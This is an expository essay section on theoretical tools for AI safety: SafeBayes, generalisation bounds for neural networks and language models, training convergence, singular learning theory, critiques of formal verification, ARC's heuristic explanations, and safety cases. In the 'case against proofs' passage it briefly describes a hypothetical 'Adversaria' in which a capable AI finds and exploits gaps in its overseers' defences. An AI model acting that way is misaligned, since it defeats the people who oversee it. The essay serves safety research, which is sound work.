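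In Bayesian updating, a group of hypotheses gains weight when its combined prediction fits the data, even if every member is a poor predictor. For example, many complicated hypotheses might all predict 0 when the factors are 0 but disagree elsewhere. Their combined prediction is confident at the zero points, and their disagreement acts like extra noise everywhere else. The real data have this pattern, and no single hypothesis in the model can express it, so the group fits the data better than the best single hypothesis does.

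A learner also takes longer to rule out bad hypotheses when its model is wrong. Suppose it considers only two success rates, 20% and 80%. If the true rate is 80%, the chance that it fails to favour 80% after 50 trials is about two in a million. If the true rate is 60%, then 80% is still the better of the two, but the chance of failing to favour it is about one in ten. When a class contains a great many hypotheses, there are many more ways for a bad one to come out ahead by chance.

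Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, makes the learner update more slowly. It takes the probability each hypothesis gave to the data and raises it to a power η below 1. In one experiment it chose η = 0.4, which makes 100 data points count as 40. SafeBayes picks η by testing how well single hypotheses drawn from the learner's current beliefs would have predicted each next point. It tests them singly because a group's combined prediction can be accurate even when its members' predictions are not. With this change, the learner needed about twice as many points as it did with the correct model, which is as good as one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information.

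The evidence is experimental, and Grünwald and van Ommen chose the data to produce the failure. They don't know how often real data produce it. When the zero points were only approximately zero, the failure was smaller. The theorem about SafeBayes requires a strong condition that ordinary regression does not meet, so it does not cover the experiments in which SafeBayes did well. Other standard methods, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses are a more radical response, because they leave unspecified whatever the model can't describe.

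### Generalisation bounds for large networks

For a neural network, the most basic thing to establish is that its performance on the training data carries over to new cases from the same source. Theorems about this are called generalisation bounds. The simplest one applies Hoeffding's inequality to all |H| possible networks together, as the PAC guarantee does for candidate systems. With m independent examples and probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

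error on new cases ≤ error on the training data + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With 10,000 examples, the last term is about 745. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules out no possible error rate. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 555 billion examples.

Theorists hoped to get better bounds by counting only the networks that training is likely to produce, such as those whose weights stay near their starting values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested bounds of this type on five-layer networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Using ten times as much training data reduced the networks' errors by a factor of about 2.7, but it made the bounds nearly five times larger because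 the weights moved further from their starting values. The problem was less severe when training processed more examples at a time.

They also constructed cases in which every bound of this kind must fail. In these cases, a network can be right on almost all inputs but wrong on every example in a slightly altered copy of its training data, and that copy looks like an ordinary data set. A uniform bound has to hold for all the networks and nearly all data sets at once, so it has to account for a network being tested on the data set it gets entirely wrong. Such a bound fails even if it covers only networks with tiny error rates. The result does not cover training that deliberately keeps the weights small.

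The approach that has made progress replaces the number of possible networks with the length of the shortest description of the one that training found. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related idea to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for a neural network, a small one that reads digits. Later work obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models, but such a bound can be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves that the small language model GPT-2 has a loss of at most 14.84 bits per word or word fragment, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This is like narrowing the next word from 50,000 candidates to 29,000. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, which corresponds to about 165 candidates. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

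Fine-tuning gives much better figures, because a developer has to describe only the change to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained billion-parameter models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. With m training prompts, many sampled answers per prompt and a change that takes C bits to describe, true accuracy is below measured accuracy by at most about

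√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a change of 100 bits costs 6.4 percentage points and one of 1,000 bits costs 19. An ordinary fine-tuning run that adjusts a million 16-bit numbers gets a vacuous bound.

So Zhu and colleagues compress the model drastically. They train a teacher model without restrictions, then train a student to imitate it while adjusting only a handful of numbers, and then round those numbers. The theorem permits this because the penalty in its bound depends only on the length of the final description, not on the search that led to it. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above that of the original model and within 6% to 11% of that of the fine-tuned model.

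These are real guarantees about large models, but they hold only if the prompts are drawn independently from a fixed source. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and use, which most agents will face. The original model must also not have seen the training prompts before, which is hard to confirm for a model trained on much of the internet. Each guarantee covers only the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that earlier work likewise proved a bound for a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with two bits per parameter, not for the model that people use.

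A developer who wants to certify a finished model can do better by testing it on held-out data. A test on 10,000 fresh prompts gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence and requires no compression. Generalisation bounds are more interesting as explanations, since they might indicate in advance which training methods will work. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for language models that tighten as model and data grow together, because larger models' losses vary less and their weights can be rounded more coarsely. Theory and measurement now at least agree on the direction of the trend, which they did not in 2019.

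### What training converges to

Prover-estimator debate and similar proposals need training to reach a particular kind of solution, which is a stronger requirement than generalisation. On a smooth loss function, gradient descent with small enough steps provably reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, at a known rate, but that point may be a poor solution. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect fit when one exists, even for a network with three nodes.

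Theorists have proved more for extremely wide networks. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly if a two-layer network is wide enough. But their theorem requires a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, which is about 10¹⁸ neurons for 1,000 examples, ignoring other factors. Each weight in such a network barely changes during training, whereas practical networks appear to owe much of their success to learning new features.

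Two competing networks are harder to analyse than one. Suppose one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow the slope with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles every 139 steps. No-regret algorithms avoid this in simple zero-sum games, where their average play approaches an equilibrium. This result does not apply to debate training, because averaging neural networks' weights is not the same as averaging their play.

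Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed and Timaeus applies to neural networks, aims to predict which solution a learner will prefer. After n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × (average loss) + λ ln n.

The number λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. In ordinary statistical models it is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much smaller, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. If one solution's loss is 0.001 lower than another's but its λ is 50 higher, the learner switches to it after about 670,000 examples.

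The formula also suggests why more data may fail to remove a bad habit. In the CoinRun experiment, "run to the right" and "run to the coin" fitted the training levels equally well. If "run to the right" has the smaller λ, a Bayesian learner will prefer it however many levels of the same kind it sees. Alignment researchers would like to predict dangerous habits this way before they appear. However, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of an October 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, notes that gradient descent only approximates Bayesian learning. It compares such theories to physicists' spherical cows, which are deliberately wrong models that make one feature simple enough to study.

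### The case against proofs

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the hardest gap is between any model and the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and so is software, so a proof about a program can cover everything that matters for certain purposes. But a proof that an AI will not harm people requires a model of people, cells, weather and machines, and Dickson expects such models to remain crude for the threats that matter most. Verifiers would also need precise measurements of the world's starting state, which nobody can obtain. Better AI would not remove the obstacle quickly, because the missing knowledge has to come from slow experiments. Nor can a proof simply be supplied with a physical device, as it can with a file, because someone has to inspect the device to confirm that it matches the description, and keep inspecting it.

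If Dickson is right, the gatekeeper for a DNA synthesis machine could prove that an order matches no sequence on a list of known hazards, but not that the DNA is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the proof covers only the world model, and respond by making the model cautious. This caution helps with uncertainty the modellers know about, but not with a biological mechanism they have left out.

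Other sceptics doubt that proofs are necessary. Neural networks became useful without theorems to explain them, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, anyone who ignored the bounds and measured the error would have drawn the right conclusion. Irving's talk describes a world, "Basinland", where this approach would work. Alignment there is difficult, but developers who get a system roughly right can improve it step by step with several imperfect methods. In "Adversaria", by contrast, a capable system finds and exploits any gap in its overseers' defences, and tests of average behaviour are falsely reassuring. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* says that nobody knows which world we are in, and that the answer may depend on how developers train their systems.

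Defenders of proofs reply that a proof narrows the doubt to specific assumptions that people can examine. Cryptographers usually prove that a code is secure if a particular mathematical problem is hard, and researchers everywhere can then test that assumption by trying to solve the problem. An explicit assumption is also easier to check. Grünwald and van Ommen's model assumes equal noise everywhere, which is visibly false because half of the data points are identical. Someone who only knew that Bayesian regression usually works would have no reason to check the noise.

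The analogy with cryptography is imperfect because cryptographers make assumptions about fixed mathematical problems, whereas the assumption that training converges to a good solution is about a particular network and data set. Developers therefore have to check it again for every new model. Still, Dickson's argument is mainly about the physical world, so it does little to undermine a proof about what a debate game rewards or whether a firewall's code has a certain flaw. Such proofs establish less than the safety of a whole system, but they don't depend on a model of biology.

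### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, is looking for something between a test and a proof. A *heuristic explanation* would use a network's internal structure to estimate how often the network behaves in a certain way, without ruling out every exception. In 2022 Christiano and his colleagues Eric Neyman and Mark Xu based this approach on a presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* lists heuristic explanations among the methods that use a model's internals and could complement debate, which uses only its outputs.

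Suppose a network causes harm only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high for one input in 10,000. A researcher who knows of no connection between the signals would treat them as independent and estimate that one input in 100 million causes harm. Supporting that estimate by testing would take about 300 million inputs, all harmless, and a proof would have to rule out every way the signals might be related. If the researcher then finds that one signal is high in a tenth of the cases where the other is, the estimate rises to one in 100,000. Later arguments can overturn a heuristic explanation in this way, but not a correct proof.

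This approach could let researchers estimate the risk of a disaster that has never occurred in testing. The danger is that the two signals, like the failures of the separately written aircraft programs Butler and Finelli described, may look independent when they are not. ARC's answer is that an explanation must account for the connections that training has built into the network, including any that raise both signals together. It is not yet known whether anyone can find such explanations for large networks. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs that produce those outputs worked better still.

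### Safety cases

A developer can write a safety case, which brings together the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Nobody expects one theorem to establish that a whole system is safe. British regulators have relied on safety cases since 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), AISI expected safety cases for AI to combine experiments, mathematical arguments and negative evidence, such as a capable and well-motivated team failing to break the safeguards. AISI was unsure whether formal proofs would scale to the most advanced models.

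How much a theorem adds to a safety case depends on the case's other claims. The debate safety case rests on four claims. If a company is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 20%. A perfect proof of what the debate game rewards would lower that maximum only to 15%, because the claims about training, deployment and how much harm errors would do would be as doubtful as before. Writing the case down at least helps the company see which claims to work on next.

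OpenAI has begun to adopt the method. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards and acknowledged that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards that a safety case could draw on: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

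Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most safety cases for AI start when the system is finished and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Passengers can trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its development, not only because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues also found a framework that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", where a company uses a document merely to approve what it has already decided to do.

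OpenAI's plan to require documents during training partly answers this criticism. Theorems could also help, since developers can have a theorem about a training method before they train anything, when the design is still easy to change. But Feakins and colleagues' standard also applies to the theorem's assumptions. A company that checked those assumptions for one model would have to check them again after every change to the data, the reward or the tools the agent can use.
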